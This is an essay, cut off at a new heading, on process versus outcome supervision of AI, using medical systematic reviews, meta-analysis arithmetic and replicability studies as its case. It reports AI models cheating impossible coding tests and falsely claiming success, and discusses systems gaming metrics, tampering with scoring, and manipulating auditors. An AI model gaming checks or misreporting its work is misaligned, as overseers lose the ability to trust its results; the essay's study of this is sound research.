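# Does following a codified expert protocol make AI reasoning trustworthy?

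## Why would anyone have an AI follow an expert protocol?

Many professions write down the steps and rules their members should follow to reach a conclusion. Such a protocol tells an accountant how to audit a company or a medical researcher how to weigh the evidence on a drug. The medical version is the systematic review, which finds, selects, appraises and combines all studies on a question by rules that reviewers fix in advance. Some AI researchers want AI systems to work the same way. People would then check the system's work against steps that experts recognise, instead of judging only the final answer.

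The proposal relies on a distinction between outcome supervision, which judges or trains a system on its final answer or the results that follow from it, and process supervision, which judges or trains it on the steps it takes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a mathematical treatment of inspection in long operations, defines the difference precisely. Under outcome supervision, the learner receives n pairs, (τ₁, R₁) to (τₙ, Rₙ), where each τ is a trajectory, or one run of the system, and each R is that run's result. The trajectories include every intermediate state, but no step is labeled correct or incorrect, so the only evidence about a step is whether runs that get it right tend to end differently from runs that get it wrong. Under process supervision, each step has its own label. In a middle case, every k-th step has a label, and this becomes outcome supervision once k reaches the length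 of the task.

A system that writes out its reasoning is therefore under process supervision only if somebody grades the steps. The definition also assumes that each step has a correct grade, which is easier to believe for algebra than for a judgement on whether a clinical trial is good enough to count as evidence.

### One task, two kinds of supervision

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made an influential case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022 by Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning for deliberation. They credited anything new in it mainly to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

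One of their examples is an adviser for business decisions. A developer could build it by outcomes, training a neural network on trades, product launches and hiring decisions and reinforcing whatever brought good returns. The network would come to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A developer building it by process would instead train the network to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and would give the supervisor AI tools to examine each option thoroughly before anyone acts on it.

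Judging a decision by its result can give a different answer from judging it beforehand. Outcome supervision gives full marks to a reckless launch that happens to succeed and none to a careful one that fails because of a recession. The process-based adviser avoids that problem, but it learns only what its supervisor can recognise as good beforehand, which limits how good its advice can get.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between outcome-based and process-based designs. An outcome-based search engine is tuned until users rate its results highly. A process-based one answers questions that a careful reader would ask about a page, such as whether its author is an expert in the field, using a small model for each question. A mixed version keeps the questions but uses the ratings to weight each one.

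### Why not just reward good results?

Ought's argument starts from tasks that have no outcomes to reward, at least not in time for training. Its examples are forecasts over several decades (such as the long-term consequences of vaccines), public policy, institutional planning, and AI safety research. Outcome data for these tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather, but data on whether a video held someone's attention or a short conversation changed someone's mind is easy to collect. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve faster at persuasion than at planning. Ought wanted it to help as much with planning as with persuasion.

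Later work on training supports the premise. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, observes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task gets longer. According to the survey, feedback on individual steps has been shown to help, but human labels for every step are too expensive for developers of such agents. Much recent research is therefore on substitutes for these labels, such as process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning.

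The other half of the argument is that AI systems can game the metrics they are rewarded on. Nobody can write down everything they want from a long-term plan, so developers reward a proxy, which does not fully separate what is good from what seems good. A capable enough system will raise its score in whatever way is easiest, including tampering with the sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the scoring. This was mostly a forecast in 2022, when Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics.

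AI models are now better at gaming outcome measures. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects figures from AI developers' own reports. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These are worst cases, because an impossible task leaves no honest way to pass. Still, they show the behaviour that worried Ought, even in coding, where outcome measures are about as clear as they get.

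When we can't check outcomes, we can only judge a system by whether it is built in the right way. People already trust many things on that basis. Stuhlmüller and Byun point to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan well. Archaeologists can't go back and check the age of the oldest stone tools. They date the tools by the layer of sediment around them, and date the layer by iron-bearing minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field.

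The examples are good, but perhaps more favorable to the argument than most. In these cases, the parts have a track record even though the whole does not. Engineers can test a telescope's modules on the ground, and physicists can test how minerals record a magnetic field.

### The iron supplement review

Ought's main example was the literature review. Suppose a reader wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest starting with a process like this:

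1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, which supplements, what benefits the reader hopes for, and how the answer will settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers, using the question and related terms.
3. For each study, ask whether it addresses this question or a close one, in people similar to the reader. Ask whether it is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns treatments by chance, or a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies statistically. Ask whether its risk of bias (how far its design or conduct may have distorted the result) is low enough to accept, with no glaring criticisms outstanding.
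4. Throw out every study that fails any of these tests.
5. If any studies remain, combine them into a summary answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and go back to the search.

They call this "far from a great process", and it is plainly a sketch. But a person can look at each step and say whether it makes sense, which is what they want. It also suits a task where they expect "correct answers only when it's based on a good process".

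According to that claim, a good process is necessary for a correct answer, or at least for one not reached by luck. But supervising the steps is useful only if a good process also makes a correct answer likely. A reader could accept that careless reviews of iron supplements are worthless and still doubt that a careful one would reach the right conclusion.

Literature review was also a practical choice because medicine had already developed a process for it. Designers of process-based systems normally have to invent the process, and one forum commenter on Ought's post worried that nobody had laid out the right processes for models to follow. The follow-up post *Elicit* (2022) describes the systematic review as "a vetted, explicit process" for identifying and aggregating research reproducibly, and reports that it gave Ought benchmarks for measuring progress.

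### Splitting a long task into short ones

None of this works unless the long task breaks into pieces that someone can judge separately. Ought calls this factored cognition, which means dividing sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could answer much harder ones if, during those minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that the answer comes back at once. Each copy could then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The question is which problems you could solve this way, and which you couldn't solve however many assistants you added.

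Limiting each contribution to 15 minutes makes supervision possible. Contributors do not need to understand the whole problem, so checkers do not either. People can demonstrate the small tasks, and a model can learn from the demonstrations. Choosing how to split a problem is also a small task, which the system could eventually take over.

Ought (2020) first tried this with people, who evaluated structured arguments for claims about movie reviews one step at a time. Their evaluations did no better than chance at separating true claims from false ones when they had no layer of supporting argument to inspect, but beat that baseline across a range of settings when they had one or two layers. Ought concludes only that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from some invalid ones.

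In a later test with language models, *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), the team asked a model whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Their starting system picked the most relevant paragraph of the trial's paper and answered from that. It classified 71% of 48 trials correctly. In all 14 errors, the selection step had missed the passage that stated most clearly that there was a placebo. So the team split the task further. One branch listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group. Another put the question to every paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%, and among 20 trials that did use a placebo, the share whose placebo was described correctly rose from 25% to 65%.

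This supports making steps visible, since the team could see where the system failed and repair that part. The results give less support to the idea that the improvement came from steps that look right. Almost all of the gain in classification came from the paragraph branch. The branch that reasoned through the trial groups, as the researchers did when they read papers themselves, added almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might have known which group they were in, and answered "unclear". A crude keyword search reached 94%. Reppert and colleagues also state that they had the correct answers throughout. They therefore knew which runs had failed before they looked for the failing step, which nobody would know in the cases that motivated Ought's argument.

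On harder questions, some of the small tasks may be no easier to mark than the large one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another, on which experts may well disagree. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) applies process supervision to long-form writing and has a mild form of the same problem, because a passage in the middle of a text can take many acceptable forms and has no single correct label.

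The partial results also have to be combined correctly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Press and colleagues in which language models got about 40% of composite questions wrong even when they had answered every sub-question correctly. Those models and that figure are long out of date, but part of the difficulty does not depend on the model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that support the same conclusion and all rest on one unexamined assumption. Even if every paper passes inspection, someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

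### Costs and objections

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. A developer who starts with a sensible set of components can measure the final result and adjust all the components together to improve it. The score goes up, but the components gradually stop matching their labels. In both computer vision and language processing, researchers began with structured systems and then replaced them with end-to-end ones that performed much better.

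Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist the pressure to optimise for results, because one part of it would review proposed changes and reject any that made a component's role less clear. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, doubted that the people running such a system would include that rule, since they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the result themselves.

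Vendrov also questioned whether visible steps make a system easier to understand. Vendrov expected to predict a system's failures better when told what outcome it had been optimised for, and in what environment, than the failures of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Human supervision is scarce, and it might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. This seems right, or at least hard to refute, for a search engine. The argument is much weaker for a thirty-year forecast, because defining success more exactly does not make the data available any sooner. Medical questions fall in between, because a large trial may eventually settle what iron does, but the reader has to decide before then.

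Another objection is that the steps a system shows may not be the ones that matter. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that the term conflates "a plan" to have the system print out what it intends to do and audit the printouts with "a hope" that the printouts describe everything important going on inside it. Byrnes was writing mainly about Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal, which allows hours of unobserved computation between printouts. Ought's version partly answers the objection by trying to keep each unobserved stretch small, but Byrnes doubted that a system under such a limit could do much useful work.

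Byrnes also noticed that a system can learn to please its auditors. Byrnes expected training on auditors' scores to produce clear explanations of each step at first, then more elaborate ones that shade into manipulation, and even into disinformation where auditors cannot check. Byrnes thought this much less dangerous than a system that seizes resources in the real world. But it still matters to anyone who wants to rely on a conclusion, because when supervision moves from the answer to the steps, the system can game the steps instead.

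### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Most evaluation of a piece of work combines examining the work itself with considering how it was produced. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the example of a string theory textbook by some professors, which a reader can judge in both ways. There is often good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on whatever else they can check.

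An evaluator could check an AI-written review of iron supplements for adherence, replicability and validity. Adherence means that the system carried out the search, screening and appraisal as prescribed. A statement in the review that it did so is only claimed adherence, so the evaluator has to examine the work to establish actual adherence. Replicability means that a second team that carries out the steps afresh gets a consistent answer. Reproducibility, a weaker requirement, means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Validity means that the conclusion about iron is true.

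A review can follow the protocol, match another team's result, or be correct without doing all three. Two teams may follow the steps faithfully and still reach different conclusions because they chose different search terms or set different thresholds for risk of bias. They may also agree and both be wrong, if the trials that found no benefit were never published in a journal and neither team could have found them. Someone who skipped every step may still guess correctly.

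Reppert and colleagues make a related distinction in an appendix. Supervisors who know the correct answer can compare the system's work with it, but those who don't can judge the process only "by its own logic and consistency". That is enough to establish adherence, and perhaps replicability if a second team is involved, but the reader with the iron tablets wants validity and has to infer it.

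## What does the systematic review protocol prescribe, and where does it leave room for judgement?

Medical journals published literature reviews long before there was an agreed method for writing them. An expert read what seemed relevant and summarised it, and readers usually couldn't see how the expert had chosen the studies. In *The medical review article* (1987), Cynthia Mulrow checked 50 reviews published in four major medical journals between June 1985 and June 1986 against eight criteria. Forty had a clear purpose and 37 had a clear conclusion, but only one had clear methods for identifying, selecting and validating the information it used. Only three combined results numerically. No review met more than six of the criteria, and 17 met only three.

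In *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews*, Huth recalls that as editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* he at first rejected this survey, then published it with an editorial that called for more rigour. Practice changed slowly. *The medical review article revisited* (McAlister, Clark and colleagues, 1999) examined 158 reviews of clinical topics from 1996 and found that only two met all ten of its criteria and that the median review met one.

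Informal reviewing could also leave doctors with out-of-date advice. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* gives the example of thrombolysis, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Five years after a systematic review of trials showed that it reduced deaths, the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described its benefits as unproven.

Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, publishes a detailed protocol for avoiding these failures, the *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*. Its first chapter, *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), identifies bias as the main problem with informal searching and selection. Some of Cochrane's rules are mandatory, and Cochrane may refuse to publish a review that breaks one without a good reason. Others are "highly desirable", and reviewers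 may depart from them without explaining why.

### The question and the plan

Reviewers start by dividing their question into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, reviewers studying iron supplements might ask whether adults with low iron who take a daily tablet are less likely to have severe fatigue than similar adults who take a placebo. Settling the question early stops reviewers from gradually changing it to one that is easier to answer with the studies they find.

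The format does not specify how broad each part should be. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, point out that a review of older people could reasonably set its minimum age at 60, 65, 70 or 75. Choosing outcomes is no easier. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, report that the outcomes considered most important usually differ between trials of the same treatment for the same condition, and that the choice of outcomes is also inconsistent across reviews of the same condition.

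Next, the reviewers publish a plan of their methods, ideally before they know what the studies found. (They call this plan a protocol too, although it covers only one review.) Lasserson and colleagues accept that a review involves many judgements. The plan is meant to keep those judgements independent of the results, so that reviewers don't choose a method because it gives the answer they hoped for. Readers can later compare the plan with the finished review.

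This works less well than it would for a new experiment, because most of the studies already exist. Reviewers who know the field may remember that the longer iron trials were disappointing, and this may influence the follow-up limit they write into the plan without their noticing. Lasserson and colleagues therefore want each team to include methodologists who are not experts in the topic. They would still include topic experts, who understand the condition, the treatment and how the outcomes relate to one another, although some researchers would exclude such experts altogether.

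Plans also change for innocent reasons. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers often can't carry out everything they planned, and the Handbook provides a section in the finished review for reporting departures from the plan. But many reviews give readers no plan to compare with the finished work. Cumpston and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues' survey of 300 reviews from November 2020, in which fewer than half gave any information about a plan or a registration record.

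### Finding and choosing the studies

Cochrane requires reviewers to try to find as many eligible studies as possible, in any language and whether or not a journal has published them. The main danger is publication bias. When studies with unwelcome results are less likely to be published, a review that draws only on journals will make a treatment look better than it is.

Reviewers still have to decide where to look and when to stop. Li and colleagues compare the possible sources. Trial registers list studies that never reached a journal, but often contain few results. Regulators hold details unavailable elsewhere, but only for products that companies have submitted for approval. Clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators, give the fullest accounts of drug trials, but they can run to thousands of pages and are often hard to obtain. A team with six months and a good librarian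 will probably find more than a team with six weeks, though both could honestly call their search thorough.

The reviewers then screen what they found, usually by titles and abstracts first and then by full text. Cochrane requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, which protects the review against mistakes and one person's preferences. The team must also settle in advance how to resolve disagreements. A second person is desirable but optional when screening titles and abstracts. A single screener may miss eligible studies, since a study cited in Queen's University Library's guide for reviewers found that double screening picked up additional ones at both stages.

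The same guide quotes the Handbook's warning that inclusion decisions are among the most influential in a review and "involve judgement". Deeks and colleagues give the example of a trial in which most but not all participants fall within the review's age range. A second screener will catch a colleague who misread the ages, but won't question the decision if both think "most" is good enough.

### Extracting data and judging bias

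Reviewers often make mistakes even when copying numbers out of trial reports, seemingly the most mechanical step. Li and colleagues cite one study that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews, and another that found substantial errors in at least 7 of 27. Peer reviewers and editors rarely notice these errors. Cochrane therefore requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Li and colleagues cite another study in which this produced fewer errors than having one person extract the data and a second person check it.

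Two careful people can copy different numbers from the same report, because trials often give several results for one outcome. For example, an iron trial that measured fatigue on two scales at three visits, and reported both the final score and the change from the start, would have twelve results for fatigue. Li and colleagues warn that results can vary greatly depending on which data reviewers select. They recommend putting a rule in the plan, such as a ranking of preferred measures, the result with the median effect, or an average of all eligible results. Any of these rules would prevent cherry-picking, but they won't always give the same number.

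The reviewers also depend on what the trialists wrote. Li and colleagues advise designing the extraction form to record whether the trialists *reported* that participants were unaware of which treatment they received, rather than whether participants *were* unaware, because the article may not fully reflect what happened. Reviewers therefore cannot be sure that a trial followed its reported methods, and their own readers have the same problem with the review.

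To judge how far each result can be trusted, Cochrane reviewers use a tool called RoB 2, which Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe. It covers five sources of bias:

- the way the trial assigned people to treatments
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- the way the trial measured the outcome
- selective reporting of results

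Under each heading, reviewers answer a series of fairly factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed rating for that heading of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst of the five headings' ratings. This procedure makes it harder for reviewers to dismiss a trial as badly run just because they dislike its result.

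This step looks more like what advocates of process supervision want than any other in a review, because it breaks a large judgement into small questions with a fixed set of answers. But the reviewers decide the final rating. Higgins and colleagues instruct them to check each proposed rating and change it where they think that is appropriate, giving a written reason.

Answering the questions can also require judgement. One question is whether the trial hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff who enrolled participants, since staff who can see the next assignment may steer certain patients towards or away from it. If the report of a large trial omits this, but an experienced trials unit ran the study for a regulator, Higgins and colleagues consider "probably yes" a reasonable answer instead of "no information". The algorithm treats "probably yes" the same as "yes", so a reviewer who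 knows the unit's reputation could give the trial a better rating than one who doesn't.

The rating also depends on what the reviewers want to know. A health service may care about the effect of prescribing iron, including to people who forget to take it, while a patient may care about the effect of taking it. The tool has different questions for each case. Each rating applies to a single result, not to a whole trial. In Cochrane's example, a trial's figures for deaths are at low risk of bias at the end of treatment but at high risk two years later.

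### Pooling the results

Reviewers don't have to pool results at all. Deeks and colleagues caution that an average can mislead when trials disagree considerably, particularly if they point in opposite directions. If the reviewers do go ahead, each trial contributes an estimate of the effect, Yᵢ, and a standard error, SEᵢ, which measures how imprecise that estimate is. The simplest method, a fixed-effect meta-analysis, gives each trial a weight of 1/SEᵢ² and takes the weighted average:

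pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × 1/SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

A trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. Simply counting the trials for and against a treatment would give a study of 50 people as much weight as a study of 5,000. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1 ÷ √Σ(1/SEᵢ²), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

A random-effects model assumes instead that the trials estimate different but related effects, so it adds an estimate of the variance between trials to each SEᵢ², which makes the weights more equal. Statisticians disagree about when to use each model, and Deeks and colleagues don't recommend one for all cases. The choice can matter a lot when small trials give systematically different results from large ones, because a random-effects model gives small trials relatively more influence.

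Much can depend on a decision that reviewers make before any of this arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Four trials compare iron tablets with a placebo and count the participants who still have severe fatigue at the end. The risk ratio is the risk in the iron group divided by the risk in the placebo group, so a value below 1 favours iron. Reviewers pool the logarithms of the risk ratios and convert the result back to a risk ratio.

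| Trial | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Weight (1/SE²) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 0.74 (0.55 to 0.99) |
| B | −0.25 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 0.78 (0.53 to 1.15) |
| C | −0.10 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) |
| D | +0.10 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 1.11 (0.75 to 1.64) |

The weights add up to 138.9, and the weighted log risk ratios add up to −21.5. Dividing the second sum by the first gives a log risk ratio of −0.155, or a risk ratio of 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.01. The interval includes 1, so the reviewers can't rule out that iron has no effect. They would probably report an uncertain benefit.

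Now suppose that trials A, B and C followed people for six months and trial D for two years, and that the plan allows only first-year results, so trial D is excluded. The remaining weights add up to 113.9 and the weighted log risk ratios to −24.0, which gives a pooled log risk ratio of −0.211. The risk ratio is now 0.81, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.97, so the effect that was uncertain with trial D included is now statistically significant.

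Both plans are defensible. Many participants may stop taking their tablets within a year, in which case a two-year result reveals little about iron. But someone deciding whether to take iron may well want to know whether the benefit lasts. Deeks and colleagues list the choice of eligible time points among many decisions that can be arbitrary or unclear. A more sophisticated model would not help here either. The simplest random-effects method gives the same answers as the fixed-effect one, with or without trial D, because the results vary no more than we would expect from chance alone.

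The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the first result was already close to the boundary of significance. If all four trials had shown a large benefit, leaving one out would hardly have mattered. The two pooled estimates are similar and their intervals mostly overlap, so the evidence has changed only a little, but a reader who checks only whether the effect is significant will reach the opposite conclusion.

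Reviewers can expose this kind of fragility with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with a different choice. For the iron trials, this would take a couple of minutes. Cochrane rates sensitivity analysis as highly desirable but does not make it mandatory. Ten decisions with two reasonable options each would produce 1,024 versions of the review, so the team has to judge which alternatives are worth running. Deeks and colleagues add that reviewers discover many of the issues only during the review, too late to include them in the original plan.

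### Grading the certainty

A pooled estimate does not show how much confidence it deserves. Four badly run trials can produce the same risk ratio and interval as four good ones. The last step is therefore to grade the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane uses a system called GRADE, which *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail.

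Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers can lower the grade for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias in the trials
- inconsistent results
- indirect evidence, for instance from a different kind of patient
- an imprecise estimate
- suspected publication bias

Reviewers usually lower the evidence's GRADE rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. They have to judge how serious each problem is, even after rating the trials for bias. If the trials have "some concerns" on RoB 2, GRADE allows reviewers to treat this as either no real limitation or a serious one. A "high" rating can count as serious or very serious, so two teams could agree on the bias in every trial and still grade the evidence differently.

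Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. For clots in surface veins, eight studies with 1,804 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.45, which would mean stockings more than halve the risk. But the confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.13, and the reviewers lowered the grade of the evidence to moderate because they could not rule out a small increase in risk.

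If reviewers judged the iron trials in the same way, they would lower the certainty of the result from all four by one level for imprecision, because its interval reaches 1.01, but they might not lower the certainty of the result from three. The follow-up limit could therefore raise both the certainty grade and the estimated benefit, even though it removes evidence. Schünemann and colleagues advise against describing results as statistically significant or not significant when explaining a grade, but whether the interval includes "no effect" can still influence the grade.

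### Rules for conduct, reporting and appraisal

The Handbook contains rules for conducting a review. PRISMA 2020 covers reporting, with a 27-item checklist of what a finished review should disclose, such as its eligibility criteria, its search strategy and how it combined the results. AMSTAR 2 is for appraisal, in which someone else judges how well the reviewers did their work. Its 16 questions, seven of which its developers treat as critical, lead to an overall rating of confidence from high to critically low. The GRADE Working Group's *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (2026) recommends the AMSTAR checklist to readers who want to know whether a review handled study quality and synthesis properly.

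PRISMA is a standard for reporting a review, which people often confuse with conducting one. A team that "followed PRISMA" may only have described a method rather than followed one. As Cumpston and colleagues write, "good reporting cannot improve poor conduct". A team that searched a single database and reported this accurately has met the reporting standard for that item, but its search is still poor. A careful team can also write up its work so badly that nobody can tell how careful it was.

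Appraisal comes closest to what a supervisor of an AI system would do, but an appraiser usually has only the report and perhaps the plan. Two teams could review the iron trials, one with a one-year limit and one without, and both could write their plans in advance, search widely, work in pairs and disclose everything PRISMA requires. An appraiser using AMSTAR 2 would have no reason to rate one review above the other, although one found a significant benefit and the other did not.

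A third team might first run the analysis with all four trials, dislike the result, and only then introduce the one-year limit. Its finished review could be identical to the first team's. An appraiser who looked up a dated public plan would see the change, but the plan would not help if the team already knew trial D's result when writing it.

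## Do two teams following the same protocol reach the same result?

Readers who can't tell from a finished review how well the reviewers worked can ask another team to repeat it. The REPRISE project, led from Monash University in Australia, set out to do this for reviews of health, social, behavioural and educational interventions. *The REPRISE project* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for one team to repeat each of 30 reviews and for 15 teams to repeat each of two others. In the end, four people repeated parts of ten reviews.

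A second team can recalculate the original team's figures, follow its published methods, or start over from the same question. The more of the work it redoes, the more chances it has to reach a different result.

### Recalculating the result

Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested the arithmetic of meta-analyses in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, as part of REPRISE. They began with 296 reviews from November 2020. They counted 175 of these as reproducible without testing them, because the reviewers had published a chart from Cochrane's own software, and such charts almost always show every study's figures and the statistical method. They tried to recalculate the first meta-analysis in each of the other 121.

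For 104 of the 121, both the pooled estimate and the width of its confidence interval were within 10% of the original. Seven fell outside that range, and ten lacked usable data. No recalculated result changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked 118 authors for their data and analysis code, and 22 sent something. All 22 of those meta-analyses were reproducible, compared with 82 of the other 99. Some of this gap may be due to differences between authors who reply to such requests and those who don't, and in seven of the 22 cases the files contained no information beyond what was in the article. When the files helped, it was usually because of the code. Reviewers often write only that they used a "random effects" meta-analysis, which could refer to any of several methods.

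So two teams with the same numbers will nearly always get the same answer, even if someone copied a number wrongly from the original trials. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the numbers against those trials.

### Repeating the searches

In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) started from an earlier stage of the review process. They looked for reviews that reported their full search strategies, the number of records each search found, and data for every study in the first meta-analysis, which could include no more than ten studies. Only ten of REPRISE's 300 reviews qualified, and their detailed reporting and small meta-analyses should make them among the easiest to repeat.

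Two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, were able to rerun 45 of the 46 original searches, using the original date limits. The original teams had reported counts for 43 of these. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches, and the other's did in 21. The specialists also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45 searches, despite following the same instructions. They attributed most of the differences from the original counts to syntax errors, limits that the reviewers had not disclosed, and differences between search platforms and their default settings. Hamilton and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Rethlefsen and colleagues, in which 41 of 88 repeated searches returned about as many records as the original.

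These figures may overstate the problem, because a search can return hundreds of extra irrelevant records and still find the same trials. Hamilton and colleagues did not screen the records from the new searches, so we don't know whether those records included trials that the original reviewers missed.

This also limits what the rest of the study can show. The researchers repeated the meta-analyses using the articles that the original reviewers had included or excluded, so any trial the original search missed was missing from the repeat too. Two teams that ran their own searches might well have agreed less.

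### Repeating the selection and extraction

Two experienced reviewers, who had not seen the original results, then screened 185 full articles and disagreed with the original teams on 13. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.82. Agreement was much worse in some reviews than in others. In a review of sleep deprivation as a treatment for depression, the original team pooled six studies, but the replicators found only three of them eligible. In a review of surgery for oesophageal cancer, the original team accepted eight of 12 articles and the replicators accepted 11.

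Four of the 13 disagreements arose because the project's coordinator had passed on the eligibility criteria incompletely or incorrectly. Another four arose because the review had stated its criteria incompletely or ambiguously. Three were the replicators' mistakes, and two remained unexplained.

The replicators and the original teams both extracted data for 46 study estimates, and 19 of these differed for reasons other than software. The most common reason, in eight cases, was that the review was unclear about which of several results to take from a trial report. In seven, the two teams had read slightly different numbers off a graph. Only three differences came from errors by the original reviewers, such as counting participants twice, and one had no known cause.

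Hamilton and colleagues called a meta-analysis "fully replicable" if the repeat came within 10% of both the pooled estimate and the width of its interval. Eight of the ten meta-analyses failed this test. The test is harsh when a treatment has little effect, because they compared ratios on a logarithmic scale. A negligible change in a risk ratio, from 0.98 to 0.97, counts as a difference of about 50%.

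They therefore also checked whether a result had changed direction or statistical significance, which they called a meaningful difference. Only one of the ten had, because of a single study with a much longer follow-up than the others. The original reviewers had left that study out for this reason, but the coordinator had not told the replicators, who included it. A follow-up limit also decided the result in the invented iron trials.

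The replicators then saw the original results and decisions, corrected their own errors, and sometimes wrote to the original reviewers for an explanation. They reversed 10 of their 13 disputed screening decisions. After these corrections, five meta-analyses still failed the 10% test, but none differed meaningfully from the original.

The corrected figures come from replicators who had learned the original team's unwritten rules. They therefore show whether the team's result follows from those rules, but not whether an independent team would have reached it, which is what readers usually want to know. The blinded figures, however, understate agreement, because some of the disagreement came from the coordinator's mistakes rather than from the reviews.

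Even the corrected results were fragile. In one meta-analysis, the replicators had estimated some figures from survival curves, using an algorithm that performs poorly when articles omit certain details, as these did. When they removed those figures, the result was no longer statistically significant. In another, they added a study whose average they had to estimate from its median and range, and the result reversed direction. With both changes, two of the ten meta-analyses differed meaningfully and six failed the 10% test. The replicators thought of these two analyses only after the fact, but reviewers routinely face such choices.

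Ten reviews are too few to give a reliable rate. For zero meaningful differences in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 28%. Hamilton and colleagues concede that their definition of "meaningful" is crude, since an effect can shrink enough to matter to patients without losing statistical significance. They doubt a finer measure would have altered their conclusions, because most of the changes were small.

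### Mistakes in carrying out the steps

An older study is less reassuring. In *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions* (2010), Ford, Guyatt and colleagues collected every meta-analysis of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome published up to June 2008. Eight had usable data. For each, they checked which trials met the reviewers' own eligibility criteria, looked for eligible trials the reviewers had missed, and extracted the data again.

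In five of the eight reviews, between 13% and 29% of the included trials were ineligible. Six reviews missed eligible trials, 17 different ones in total. All eight contained extraction errors, which made 15 of the 16 reported pooled effects wrong. When Ford and colleagues recalculated the effects, five changed by at least 10% and another four changed in statistical significance. Doctors using these reviews might therefore have relied on noticeably wrong numbers for more than half of the effects.

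The contrast with REPRISE is probably due in part to the choice of reviews. Ford and colleagues examined both good and bad reviews across a whole field, while Hamilton and colleagues chose only the best-reported ones. Ford and colleagues also looked for missing trials. But their eight reviews of one condition may not be typical either. Hamilton and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who investigated 201 reviews of side effects and found that 17% of the extracted data were wrong. By Hamilton and colleagues' definitions, 42% of those meta-analyses would not have been fully replicable, but fewer than 10% would have given meaningfully different results.

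Most of the mistakes were in extracting data. Hamilton and colleagues count 80 of these in Ford and colleagues' study, compared with 57 cases of a trial wrongly included or missed. The reviewers who wrongly included trials had misapplied their own stated rules, so they followed their protocol less closely than they claimed. These findings are fairly encouraging for process supervision, because someone with the rules and the trial reports can catch such errors without knowing whether the drugs work. The checker does need the trial reports, because someone who read only the finished reviews would have missed most of the errors.

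### Two centres, one set of patients

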